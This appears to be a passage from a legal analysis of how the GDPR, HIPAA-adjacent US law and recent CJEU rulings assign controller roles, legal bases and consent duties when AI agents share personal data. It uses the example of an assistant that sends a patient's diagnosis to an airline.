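The CJEU's most recent major judgment on the subject makes it harder to claim processor status. It concerns Russmedia, which runs an online marketplace in Romania. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that used a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award, treating Russmedia as a mere host.

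In December 2025 the CJEU held that Russmedia, which operated the marketplace, was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. A user placed the advertisement, but it reached the public only because of the marketplace, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). Russmedia also could not rely on EU law's liability exemption for hosts.

Woods (2025) explains the court's reasons in more detail in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*. Russmedia's terms gave it "considerable freedom to exploit the information", including rights to modify content and pass it to partners, so it was not publishing solely for the advertiser. Russmedia also set the parameters for how advertisements spread and let people post anonymously. Woods notes that many other services have similarly broad terms.

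*CJEU Case C-492/23*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), explains that the judgment requires a marketplace to identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and to check whether the advertiser is the person whose data they contain. If not, the marketplace must refuse publication unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies.

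A provider whose assistant writes messages has more influence over their content than Russmedia had over an advertisement that a stranger wrote. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, note that the court rejected the defence that Russmedia did not determine the content. That defence would be even weaker for an assistant's provider. If a court extended the duty to check for sensitive data to such a provider, it would have to catch the diagnosis before the assistant sent the message. That seems less burdensome than screening a marketplace, because the provider's own software composed the message and could review it.

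The case may not apply broadly. Russmedia made sensitive data available to the whole internet, whereas the assistant wrote to one airline. A commentary on LexBlog argues that the site's design and the company's unusual freedom to exploit content seem to have been decisive. Woods finds it unclear how many of the court's factors must be present, although the court appears to list them as alternatives.

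Cisse and O'Connell add that the CJEU normally limits each joint controller's responsibility to its own part of the processing, so the provider would not be responsible for everything the airline later does with the booking. Like the other judgments since Brexit, the ruling does not bind UK courts.

Still, the direction of the case law is fairly clear, and the CJEU had already found an advertising standards body to be a joint controller in 2024. A provider with broad rights to reuse what its assistant reads will struggle to present itself as a processor. Russmedia poses less risk to a provider that has given up those rights, and that provider's status depends more on who chose the content and the recipient.

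### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that infringes the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing firm that a client hires to advertise to the client's customers. If the firm also uses the customer database to develop its own business, it is a controller for that use and is acting unlawfully. The airline's model host would be in the same position if it trained on passengers' messages without permission.

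The roles are less obvious when an agent picks a recipient nobody planned for. Suppose a software company runs the clinic's agent as the clinic's processor. The clinic asks the agent to arrange physiotherapy, and the agent sends the patient's diagnosis to a comparison website that neither the clinic nor the software company has heard of.

One could argue that the software company has become a controller, because choosing recipients is part of the essential means, the clinic never approved this recipient, and the company built software that chooses recipients by itself. But Article 28(10) treats a processor as a controller only if it determines the purposes as well as the means, and the agent was still trying to arrange physiotherapy for the clinic.

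Comparing agents with employees supports the same conclusion. The EDPB makes an exception to an employer's responsibility when an employee uses the data for personal ends, such as setting up a business, but an agent has no such ends. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* interprets the AEPD's guidance to mean that technical autonomy does not change how the GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors.

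Who is controller therefore depends largely on what the clinic authorised. The EDPB expects a controller to decide the categories of recipient, but not necessarily each individual recipient. If the clinic approved physiotherapists and the agent chose one, the clinic is the controller for that disclosure. The same is true if the clinic carelessly told the agent to contact anyone who might help.

If the clinic allowed the agent to write only to physiotherapists, the software company went outside the clinic's instructions when its agent wrote to the website. The EDPB notes that a processor can be liable for that in its role as processor. A single error need not count as a decision to take control of the data, regardless of who pays for it.

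This would change if the software company learned that its agent regularly writes to comparison websites and did nothing, because it would then have begun to choose those recipients knowingly. If the websites also pay the company for referrals, the company has its own purpose too, and Article 28(10) fits well.

In the case of the patient's assistant, if the provider is already the controller, its responsibility for the processing includes disclosures to unexpected recipients. It remains the controller even if none of its staff foresaw the message.

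### Agents that meet without a contract

Companies normally agree terms before they exchange personal data. But when two agents find each other at run time, the companies behind them may have no contract and may not know of each other. How serious this is depends on whether each company is a controller, joint controller or processor.

Article 28(3) requires a written, binding contract between a controller and its processor. The EDPB considers the absence of one an infringement for which a regulator can fine both. If the clinic's agent sends a medical letter to an online translation service, the service may well be a processor even though nobody agreed any terms. The clinic should also have checked beforehand that the service offers sufficient guarantees, and should repeat the check from time to time. An agent that finds a translation service by searching the web skips both the contract and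 the checks.

Joint controllers need an arrangement under Article 26 that settles, among other things, who informs the people concerned and who answers their requests. They must make the essence of the arrangement available to those people. The GDPR does not prescribe a form, but the EDPB recommends a binding document. Without an arrangement, each controller can assume that the other has informed the people concerned. Those people can exercise their rights against either controller, whatever the two have agreed.

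Separate controllers do not need a contract under either article, so the assistant's provider and the airline have not broken these rules by having none. However, they lack the contractual protections that companies often negotiate. The law firm Covington writes in *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller to controller terms* (2026) that these contracts usually require baseline security and notice of breaches that affect the shared data, and sometimes limit how the data is used. Covington adds that California's privacy regulations prescribe terms for businesses that sell personal information to third parties or share it with them.

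A contract of this kind could have required the airline to delete medical details it had not asked for and to alert the provider. Without one, the airline must work out its own duties under the GDPR. The companies may also disagree about their roles. The provider might consider itself the patient's processor, while the airline assumes the provider is a controller and has informed everyone mentioned in the message.

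One remedy is to use standard clauses, which the GDPR lets the European Commission and national regulators adopt for contracts with processors. The EDPB explains that companies may choose other terms, but must not change the standard clauses if they rely on them. A company could publish its terms alongside its agent's address and require acceptance before the agent exchanges any personal data. An electronic contract satisfies the requirement that the contract be in writing.

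The AEPD warns, however, that an agent might enter into contracts for its user by mistake or because of an attack, so it is safer for the companies themselves to accept the terms in advance than to rely on acceptance by software alone. Standard clauses also do not change who is a controller or processor, so an airline that accepts processor terms remains a controller for its own bookings.

The other remedy is an allowlist of services. Before an organisation relies on a service, the AEPD expects it to review the contract or terms and assess whether the processing is lawful, what risks it carries and whether a better alternative exists. The AEPD also suggests that agents could help by automatically checking suppliers' terms as they change.

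An allowlist suits a clinic that deals with the same laboratories and insurers every week. As a compromise, the provider of a consumer assistant could let it send unlisted companies only basic booking details and require the user's approval for anything more. The limit on content matters because an allowlist alone would not have stopped the assistant from sending the diagnosis to an approved airline.

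### Roles in the patient's case

The table below shows the roles in the Madrid version, assuming that the assistant's memory is on by default and that neither model host trains on the requests it receives. The Boston clinic falls under HIPAA, which defines its own roles.

The payment company resembles a bank in one of the EDPB's examples, which is a controller because it decides what data a payment requires and how long to keep it. The employer is the controller of its work calendar, but it did not choose the patient's private assistant or ask for the flight. It may bear some responsibility if poor security allowed the patient to connect the calendar to the assistant.

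| Operation | Organisation or person | Most likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the accounts and asking for the flight | Patient | Exempt as a private user | Using the assistant for work: possibly joint controller with the provider |
| Searching the accounts, keeping memory and logs | Assistant's provider | Controller | Keeping data only as the user instructs, with no reuse: possibly processor |
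| Running the assistant's language model | Provider's model host | Processor | Training on the requests: controller for the training |
| Replying with the flying date and diagnosis | Clinic | Separate controller | Sharing decisions on purpose and means with the provider: joint controller |
| Choosing and sending the twelve items | Assistant's provider | Controller | Patient sees and approves every item: stronger case for processor |
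| Receiving and storing the booking | Airline | Separate controller | Running a common booking platform with the provider: joint controller for the platform |
| Running the airline agent's language model | Airline's model host | Processor | Training on the requests: controller for the training |
| Taking the payment | Payment company | Separate controller | Acting only on the airline's detailed instructions: processor |
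| Keeping the work calendar | Employer | Controller of the calendar only | Supplying the assistant for business trips: controller for those trips |

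## Finding a legal basis, and whether an agent can consent for a person

In the patient's case, the assistant's provider, the clinic and the airline are probably all controllers, so each needs its own legal basis. The provider needs one for sending the travel dates, for example, and the airline needs one for receiving and storing them. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The list is exhaustive, so a company cannot justify a disclosure merely by showing that it was helpful.

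The AEPD considers that an organisation needs no new legal basis when an agent takes over a clerk's work and processes only the data the clerk did. The organisation does need one for any additional processing, such as keeping details of past trips in long-term memory.

### Contract, legitimate interests or consent

Contract is the natural basis for most of a booking. Article 6(1)(b) covers data that a controller needs to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps she requested before entering into one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) interpret "necessary" strictly and require a direct and objective link between the data and the contract, as with a delivery address for goods bought online. The patient's name, date of birth, travel dates and payment token pass this test for both companies, because the provider has agreed to book her travel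 and the airline has to issue a ticket.

The airline dealt only with the assistant, so it relies on the assistant's request counting as the patient's. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that under European law an agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user gave it, unless the other side could rely on apparent authority. If the assistant booked a flight to the wrong city, the contract might not bind the patient. The airline would then need another legal basis for keeping her data, probably a legitimate interest in sorting out the mistake.

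Legitimate interests take more work to establish. The controller must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data for that interest, and check that the person's interests and rights do not override it. The person may object, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, give the example of a payment company that checks transactions for fraud, which may well have such grounds. This basis suits the airline's fraud checks and the provider's security measures better than the booking itself.

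Consent is a poor legal basis for a booking. The EDPB considers it the wrong basis for data that a contract actually requires. The patient could withdraw her consent at any time, and the airline could not fly her if it could no longer use her name. A controller that asked for consent also cannot fall back on legitimate interests if the consent turns out to be invalid.

None of these bases covers personal data that the booking did not need. The airline could issue the ticket without the diagnosis and had no other use for it. The EDPB says that consent does not legitimise collecting data that is unnecessary for the stated purpose and fundamentally unfair to collect. The provider therefore could not make the disclosure lawful by showing that the patient had agreed to share everything.

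### Why the wheelchair request needs an exception as well

The airline needed the wheelchair request, but Article 6 alone does not make processing it lawful. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which includes health data, unless one of its exceptions applies. The CJEU interprets health data broadly. In Lindqvist, the case about the Swedish church volunteer, it held that a mention of a colleague's injured foot was health data. In 2024 it took the same view of online orders for pharmacy-only medicines, even those that need no prescription. A request for a wheelchair after surgery reveals at least as much about a person's health.

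Article 9 has no exception for contracts or legitimate interests, but it allows processing with the person's explicit consent. The EDPB illustrates this with a case very like the patient's. In its example, an airline offers help to passengers who cannot travel unassisted, and a customer requests it when she books a flight. The airline asks for her explicit consent to use the health information it needs to arrange the help. She can refuse, because the same flight remains available without assistance.

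The airline may have an alternative to explicit consent. A 2006 EU regulation gives passengers with reduced mobility, including those with temporary injuries, a right to assistance, and requires airlines to pass their requests on to the airport. This legal obligation can serve as the airline's basis for processing under Article 6. Article 9 also permits processing for reasons of substantial public interest under EU law, but only if that law contains suitable safeguards for the person. It is unclear whether the 2006 regulation, written ten years before the GDPR, contains such safeguards, so asking for explicit consent is safer.

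The assistant's provider has no such alternative, because the 2006 regulation does not require it to pass on the request, so the provider needs the patient's explicit consent to tell the airline about the wheelchair. The clinic also needs an exception for its reply. Article 9 allows the use of health data for medical care, but sending records to a consumer assistant goes beyond that, so the clinic depends on the patient's authorisation being explicit enough. Even the earliest date she can fly is health data, since it reflects a medical opinion about her recovery.

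| Items sent to the airline | Provider's basis for sending | Airline's basis for keeping | Article 9 exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, travel dates, payment token | Contract | Contract | Not needed |
| Wheelchair request | Contract | Contract or legal obligation | Explicit consent; for the airline, possibly substantial public interest |
| Diagnosis, surgery date, surgeon's name, insurance number | None | None | Needed, but none applies |
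| Sister's phone number; client's name, if the client is an individual | None | None | Not needed |

The surgeon's name is in the third row because it reveals something about the patient's health as well as identifying the surgeon. The insurance number is there because recital 35 of the GDPR counts numbers that identify a person for health purposes as health data.

Deleting the obvious health items may not be enough. The ICO warns that agents may infer special category data while pursuing a goal that does not seem to involve any. An airline's agent that received a surgeon's name and a wheelchair request could probably infer the deleted health details. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether their agents might do this. If they might, the organisation needs a legal basis and an Article 9 condition for the inference and must make people aware of it, or it can use technical restrictions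 to prevent such inferences.

### What makes consent valid

The wheelchair request depends on explicit consent, so it matters whether the assistant can give or collect that consent. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or clear affirmative action. Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as a signed form or a "yes" to a question that mentions the health data.

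Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove consent and to make any written request for it clearly distinguishable from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was freely given must also consider whether the controller made a service conditional on data that the service does not need.

The CJEU has applied these rules strictly in two judgments. One concerned Planet49, a German company that used a pre-ticked box in its online promotional games to obtain consent to advertising cookies. According to the court's press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019), leaving the tick in place is not consent. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies either, because consent must be specific. By the same reasoning, a patient does not consent to the disclosure of her diagnosis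 by pressing "book my flight".

The other case, *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020), is even closer to the problem of agents. Orange, a mobile phone company, kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its contracts contained a clause saying that customers agreed to this, and its sales staff ticked the box beside the clause before the customers signed. Orange said that the staff had first explained the choice and obtained oral consent. Customers who refused had to sign an additional form.

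The CJEU held that the ticked box did not show that the customers had consented, because they had apparently not ticked it themselves. Their signatures on the contract did not prove consent either, without some indication that they had read and digested the clause. Orange had to prove that customers had actively consented, and could not require them to actively refuse instead. The CJEU left the Romanian court to establish the facts.

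### A standing instruction to share what is needed

Suppose that when the patient installed her assistant, she told it to "share what is needed" for her bookings. This instruction authorises the assistant to contact airlines and helps the airline show that she requested the steps leading to the contract. The provider does not need her consent for her name and travel dates. But the instruction does not authorise the assistant to disclose her diagnosis, because no airline needed it.

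However, the instruction does not count as explicit consent to share health data, because it does not mention health. For consent to be informed, the EDPB requires that the person be told at least the controller's identity, the purpose, the type of data and the right to withdraw. It accepts that one consent can cover several operations with the same purpose, but considers purposes such as "improving users' experience" too vague. "Bookings" is somewhat more specific, but it could cover anything from a restaurant table to a hospital appointment.

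Consent is also harder to rely on when the assistant chooses recipients at run time. The EDPB expects the provider's consent request to name every other controller that wants to rely on that consent. The provider cannot name an airline that the assistant has not yet found, and naming only a category of recipients is not enough, although a privacy notice may do so.

A narrower instruction could work for the provider. The patient might consent to the assistant telling any airline she books with that she needs a wheelchair, and nothing else about her health. This specifies the data and the purpose, and she can easily understand what will happen. The provider could rely on her consent for its own disclosure, while the airline asks for separate consent or relies on another exception. No court has decided whether such consent is specific enough when the person does not yet know the airline's name.

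### A prompt for each disclosure

A prompt just before the message goes out avoids most of these problems, because by then the airline and the content of the message are settled. The prompt could read: "Tell this airline that you need a wheelchair, so that it can arrange one?" The patient can answer yes or no, and the provider can log the question and her answer as the proof it needs.

One measure the AEPD lists is for an organisation to require, where necessary, an express action by the user before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk. The ICO also mentions agents that ask a human for permission when they need access to personal information.

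The prompt still has to offer a real choice. If refusing to share the diagnosis cancels the whole booking, the patient's consent is not freely given, because the flight does not depend on the diagnosis. The EDPB also objects to requests that bundle several purposes. Consent would therefore be invalid if a single button covered the wheelchair, marketing by the airline's partners and long-term storage of her medical history, however clearly the screen explained them.

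The ICO doubts that explicit consent will often work for agents. It thinks people need a genuine choice, for example a service that works properly without special category data or that offers more personalisation to those who want it. The patient probably has one, since she could book without mentioning the wheelchair and phone the airline about it herself. But the ICO also says that agents' complex data flows make it harder to explain what will happen, and harder to remove information when someone withdraws consent. By the time the patient withdrew hers, the airline's agent and both model hosts would have copies. Withdrawal removes the basis for continuing to use data that depended on consent, but it does not make the earlier disclosure unlawful.

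### An agent that clicks "accept"

The airline's website may have its own consent box for health data. If the assistant ticks it without asking the patient, the airline has a record of consent to a request she never saw. The AEPD warns that an agent might consent on a user's behalf by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. It accepts that new relationships between users and other controllers can be legitimate, provided that users are not mistaken about whom they are dealing with and agents are not allowed to consent automatically "without some kind of control".

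The AEPD does not specify how much control is enough. One answer is to distinguish between an assistant that passes on a person's decision and one that makes the decision for her. If the patient reads the airline's request and tells the assistant to accept it, the assistant is only her means of replying. Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, people can consent by choosing technical settings, so they don't always have to click at the moment of processing. But if the assistant reads the request and decides that she would probably agree, the airline has obtained a prediction of her wishes, while the definition of consent requires an indication of the wishes themselves.

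People can authorise others to sign contracts for them, but the GDPR sets additional conditions for accepting a privacy request. Consent to data processing is invalid if the person was not informed, even though a contract can bind someone who never read it, and giving the airline's notice to a language model does not inform the patient. Rida sees agency law as the right framework for an agent's "I agree", and concludes that the one who consents is always a person, either the user or a legal representative.

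In an interview published by Usercentrics, which sells consent software, Will Newmark goes further and says that the law lets people delegate consent only in rare circumstances, which typically require legal documents. That is a reasonable description of an assistant with a general power to consent, but it may be too absolute when the assistant only transmits a simple choice that the patient made in advance.

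It also matters whom the agent is acting for. When the assistant ticks a box that lets its own provider share the patient's data, it is in the same position as Orange's sales staff, who ticked the box for their employer. The comparison is weaker if the assistant ticks the airline's box, because it is then acting for the patient. The airline must still prove that she consented, and a click from her software does not show that she read anything.

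Digital identity documents could help with part of this proof. Rida describes attestations in the EU's new digital identity wallet that could read "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which a merchant could verify. Signed payment mandates serve a similar purpose. Such a document proves that the patient authorised a purchase within set limits, but not that she knew an airline would receive health data. An attestation that named the data, the purpose and the recipient would be better evidence, if she had read those terms before approving it.

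### Between constant prompts and blanket permission

A rule that requires the user's approval for every item can lead her to approve requests without reading them. The EDPB acknowledges that people stop reading consent requests when they receive too many, and it expects controllers to address this problem. Zimmeck and colleagues describe the same fatigue with cookie banners, even on sites that do not use manipulative designs. An assistant that interrupts its user twelve times to book one flight will either lose her as a customer or teach her to approve requests automatically.

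Blanket permission avoids the interruptions, but it leaves the agent to decide what the person would have wanted. An article in the National Law Review argues that consent stops working when nobody can determine an autonomous agent's intent in advance. This is a strong argument against blanket permission given at installation, but a weaker one against asking the person just before a particular message is sent, when the agent has already written the text.

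People seem to make distinctions when asked clearly. Zimmeck and colleagues cite a study in which users had to make choices about cookies, and 83% accepted functional cookies while only 7% accepted the use of their data for advertising. The study did not test agents or health data, and a choice on a website differs from a prompt in the middle of a task. Still, it suggests that the number and quality of the questions matter more than whether one asks at all.

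The assistant can also ask for consent much less often if it uses the right legal basis for each item. The name, date of birth, travel dates and payment token need no consent. The seven unnecessary items need no prompt either, because the assistant should not send them. The patient would see only one question, about the wheelchair request. Asking her about all twelve items would invite her to approve disclosures that the booking does not require.

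In other tasks, an assistant may need more information partway through. The IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* proposes that the platform check the legal basis whenever an agent tries to widen its goal, for example from scheduling a follow-up to sorting health-related emails. The platform would then block the change, ask for fresh consent or refer it to a human. The AEPD suggests letting people set their preferences by category of data, processing and recipient, with lists of what they allow and what they forbid.

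Some of the people the ICO consulted thought users might gradually give an agent more access once it had proved reliable. That seems sensible for routine data such as seat preferences. It is riskier for health data, because an assistant that has handled fifty bookings correctly may never have had to decide whether to disclose a diagnosis.

### US rules that let agents act

American law more readily gives legal effect to what software does, at least for contracts. Nearly every state, including Massachusetts, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by a person. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made this way, as long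 as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

In the Boston version, the assistant can therefore buy the patient a valid ticket without her reading the airline's conditions. But these laws deal with how electronic form affects the validity of a contract or record. They do not turn the purchase into permission to disclose a diagnosis, and health privacy law has its own requirements for written authorisation. The model law also lets individuals escape the effects of certain errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but here the patient's own agent made the mistake.

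California's privacy law lets residents appoint an "authorised agent" to exercise their rights, for example to have a company delete their data or stop selling it. The agent must be a natural person or a business entity, so software does not qualify, although the company that runs an AI assistant might. A company that receives a deletion request may ask for proof of the agent's permission and ask the consumer to verify their identity. The agent may use the consumer's information only to fulfil the requests, verify identity or prevent fraud.

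These powers mainly help people restrict the use of their data. When California's law requires consent, it defines consent much as the GDPR does, and accepting broad terms of use does not count. A legal guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney can consent for the consumer. This is delegated consent, but it depends on a formal relationship between people and would not cover an assistant that a user has merely installed. The law protects only California residents, so the Boston patient could not rely on it.

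### Preferences that software can read

A person can record a choice once and have software repeat it, rather than letting an agent decide. In the early 2000s, for example, a standard called P3P let people set their browsers to accept or reject cookies by comparing a site's stated practices with their preferences. Zimmeck and colleagues explain that P3P was too complex for many websites and that browsers supported it inconsistently. Its successor, Do Not Track, was simpler, but the advertising industry largely ignored it because few laws required companies to honor it.

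Global Privacy Control (GPC) has succeeded where those failed, mainly because some laws require companies to obey it. A browser sends the GPC signal with every request to a website, telling the site not to sell the user's data, share it with third parties or use it for advertising across different contexts. The signal is binding in California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon. California's attorney general has enforced it against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, and a new California law will require browsers to offer such a signal from 1 January 2027. About 388,000 websites declared support for GPC in April 2026.

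GPC can only express a refusal, so its absence is not consent, even if the user turned it off. In the EU, Zimmeck and colleagues think regulators could treat the signal as a refusal or withdrawal of consent, or as an objection to processing based on legitimate interests. Article 21(5) of the GDPR already allows people to object by automated means but does not specify which signals companies must accept. The paper recommends giving GPC legal force, but Zimmeck also edits the GPC specification.

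An assistant that browses the web for the patient could send GPC to the airline's site. In the five states, this would restrict the sale of her data. It would not have stopped the assistant from sending the diagnosis, because GPC limits what the recipient may do with data, not what the sender discloses. The airline would also have conflicting evidence of her wishes if the browser sent GPC while the assistant clicked "accept" on a request to share data for advertising. Zimmeck and colleagues consider the validity of consent unclear in such a conflict, even when the user clicks "accept" herself.

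Another standard, IEEE 7012-2025, lets people state their privacy requirements as contractual terms. For example, a patient could propose terms that forbid a website operator from passing her data to third parties. The terms would bind an operator that agreed to them, like other contract terms, but an operator could decline, because publication by IEEE, an engineering body, does not make them law.

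The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which is not yet law, would go further. Its Article 88b would require websites to recognise signals that give consent, refuse it or object to processing, though media companies would be exempt. Zimmeck and colleagues expect that these signals would have to meet the GDPR's existing conditions for consent. The EDPB has said that consent through browser settings should be given separately for each purpose. GPC could not meet that requirement because it has only one value.

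| Mechanism | What a person can express | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Global Privacy Control | Refusal of data sales, sharing and cross-context advertising | Binding in five US states; no specific duty to obey it in the EU |
| IEEE 7012-2025 | Privacy terms for a contract | Only if the other side agrees |
| Signals under the proposed Article 88b | Consent, refusal and objection | None unless the EU adopts the proposal |

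More detailed signals would suit agents better, but they carry privacy risks. Zimmeck and colleagues warn that an unusual combination of preferences can help companies recognise the same person across websites. A preference can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. If the assistant told the airline not to store information about knee surgery, the airline would learn about the surgery.

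### People whose consent the user cannot give

The patient cannot consent for her sister, however carefully she sets her preferences. The GDPR requires an indication of the data subject's own wishes, and the sister is an adult who has not appointed anyone to speak for her. The same applies to the surgeon and, if the client is an individual, to the client. A term in the provider's contract in which users confirm that they have "obtained all necessary consents" does not create those consents, and at most gives the provider a complaint against the patient.

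Contract cannot be the legal basis for processing the sister's data either, because she has no contract with the provider or the airline. The most realistic basis is legitimate interests. Searching her email for the date of the visit could pass the legitimate interests test, since the patient has asked for help with the trip and the assistant needs the date. The provider's case is stronger if the assistant opens only messages about the trip and keeps nothing else.

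Sending the sister's phone number to the airline fails the necessity test, because the airline could issue the ticket without it. The answer might change if the airline had asked for an emergency contact and the patient had chosen her sister. The provider and the airline would still have to respect the sister's right to object, which she can use only if she knows they have her number.

It is even harder to find a legal basis for processing health data about bystanders. Suppose the sister's email also mentions that she is pregnant. Under Article 9, the provider cannot rely on legitimate interests, and it cannot realistically ask everyone who writes to its users for explicit consent. A strict reading of Article 9 would make it unlawful for a consumer assistant to read most people's inboxes.

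The provider could cite a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines, which also process sensitive data they did not seek out. The court applied the Article 9 prohibition to them, but only within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, and after a request from the person concerned. The comparison is imperfect because search engines link to pages that others have published, while an inbox is private. The judgment offers a better defence for incidentally reading the sister's message than for sending its contents to an airline.

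Ireland's Data Protection Commission discussed bystanders like the sister in its statement of 4 December 2026. It said that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access to highly private data "on an unprecedented scale". It added that connecting agents to services that hold health data poses significant risks to people's rights.

Its firm conclusions, however, concern the training of AI models. The DPC ruled out training on private messages and told companies they may not train on special category data unless they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have made commitments on this, and the discussions continue. The DPC also reminded people of their right to opt out of model training, but that right is of little use to a sister who does not know that an agent has read her messages.

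The statement therefore leaves open whether an assistant may read the sister's email to plan a trip, or may pass her number to an airline. The DPC says it will keep assessing other data protection issues with agents, together with other European regulators.

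## Limiting each message to its purpose

Even with a legal basis, a company may use only some of the personal data it holds. Article 5 of the GDPR sets two limits. Under purpose limitation, a company must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. HIPAA's minimum necessary rule similarly limits most disclosures of health information.

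A reviewer has to apply the purpose test before the necessity test, because whether the airline needed the diagnosis depends on what the message was for. The reviewer first checks whether the provider's purpose was specific enough and whether it covered sending the data to an airline, then checks whether each item of data was necessary for that purpose.

### How specific the purpose must be

Suppose the provider's privacy notice gives its purpose as "helping you with everyday tasks". Almost anything in an inbox might help with some task, so the necessity test would exclude almost nothing. The ICO warns that organisations could set their purposes too broadly to cover every potential operation. "Booking the flight you asked for" is specific enough for the necessity test, even though it doesn't name an airline or list the steps.

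The ICO also wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing, so that they can see how far each activity extends and whether it complies. The AEPD applies minimisation to individual operations within a task. In its example, an agent that answers email needs the text of a reply to check the grammar, but not the recipient's name. It needs the name to send the reply, but has no reason to analyse the text at that stage.

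The assistant can split a flight booking the same way. To compare fares, it needs the route, the dates and to know whether each airline can provide a wheelchair. It needs the patient's name, date of birth and payment token only after she picks a flight. If it asks four airlines for a quote, the three she doesn't choose never need to learn who she is.

### Whether the booking needs each item

The CJEU applied the necessity test to ticket sales in January 2025. The French rail company SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", partly so that it could address them in the customary way. The court held that a contract to carry a passenger does not require the customer's title, since the company could use a neutral greeting. Staff might need the title for some passengers, such as those on night trains with single-sex carriages, but that did not justify collecting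 it from everyone.

For the same reason, the assistant should not volunteer the date of the surgery, let alone the diagnosis. The best argument for sending the date is that some airlines ask for medical clearance after a recent operation, but if this airline asks, the assistant can confirm that the clinic has cleared the patient to fly on the day of the flight.

Minimisation also requires the data to be adequate, so an agent sometimes has to send more. A request for a wheelchair may not be enough, because airport staff need to know whether the patient can manage steps, though not why she can't. Without that information, she may be left at the bottom of an aircraft staircase, unable to board.

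### Data collected for one task and sent in another

Most of the unnecessary items came from somewhere other than the patient's request. The provider held them for one purpose and its assistant used them for another. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding whether such a new use is compatible with the original purpose:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
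- the nature of the data, especially whether it is special category data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The CJEU explained these factors in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. After a server fault, Digi copied customer data into a test database to find and fix errors. The court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes, and for a use that did not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Fixing errors that could disrupt the service might well qualify. But Digi did not delete the copy after the tests, and the GDPR's separate limit on storage barred it from keeping the data longer than the tests required.

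In the patient's case, the diagnosis is the hardest item to classify. The assistant received it while finding out when she could fly and sent it while booking the flight, so the two purposes are closely linked. One could even argue that arranging the trip was a single purpose, so no compatibility question arises. The other factors weigh against compatibility. The diagnosis is health data from a clinic, where people expect confidentiality. An airline might treat her differently because of it, and the assistant sent it in plain words with no safeguard. Even a reviewer who accepts that there was a single purpose will find that sending the diagnosis fails the necessity test.

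Sharing the sister's phone number fails more clearly. She gave it to the patient so they could talk. She has no relationship with the provider and would have no reason to expect an airline to receive the number.

Pseudonymisation can help make a new use of personal data compatible with the original purpose, according to a notice about the EDPB's guidelines that Europrivacy republished. It would be useful if the provider wanted to study how well its assistant books flights, but it does little for the booking itself, because the airline has to know who is travelling.

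The table applies both tests to the twelve items. It assumes that the provider set a reasonable purpose for each account the patient connected.

| Item | What the provider held it for | Does that purpose extend to sending it to the airline? | Does the booking need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Making bookings | Yes | Yes, to issue the ticket |
| Date of birth | Making bookings | Yes | Yes, but "one adult" is enough for a quote |
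| Travel dates | This trip | Yes | Yes, but not the reasons for them |
| Payment token | Paying for bookings | Yes | Yes, once she has chosen a flight |
| Wheelchair request | This trip | Yes | Yes, with whether she can manage steps |
| Diagnosis | Finding out when she can fly | Probably not | No |
| Surgery date | Finding out when she can fly | Probably not | No; clearance to fly is enough if the airline asks |
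| Surgeon's name | Finding out when she can fly | No | No |
| Insurance number | Storing her documents | No | No |
| Sister's phone number | Letting her read and search her email | No | No |
| Client's name, if an individual | Showing her work calendar | No | No |
| Bid price | Not personal data | Tests do not apply | Tests do not apply |

Even if the new purpose is compatible, Article 9 still applies to the health data, and the controller must tell people about the purpose before using their data for it.

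### Agents with open-ended goals

A flight is an easy case because the patient asked for one thing. *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, a September 2026 analysis by Minssen, Mark Fenwick and Paulius Jurcys, argues that agents in general do not fit this part of the law because they pursue open-ended objectives, revise their own goals and adapt as they go. It says purpose limitation becomes "functionally obsolete" if nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance.

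The argument confuses an agent's intent with a controller's purpose. The GDPR requires the company responsible to decide what it wants the data for, not to predict what the software will do next. A company can decide on a purpose without specifying how the agent will achieve it. Likewise, a human travel agent who improvises when a flight is full still has a definite purpose.

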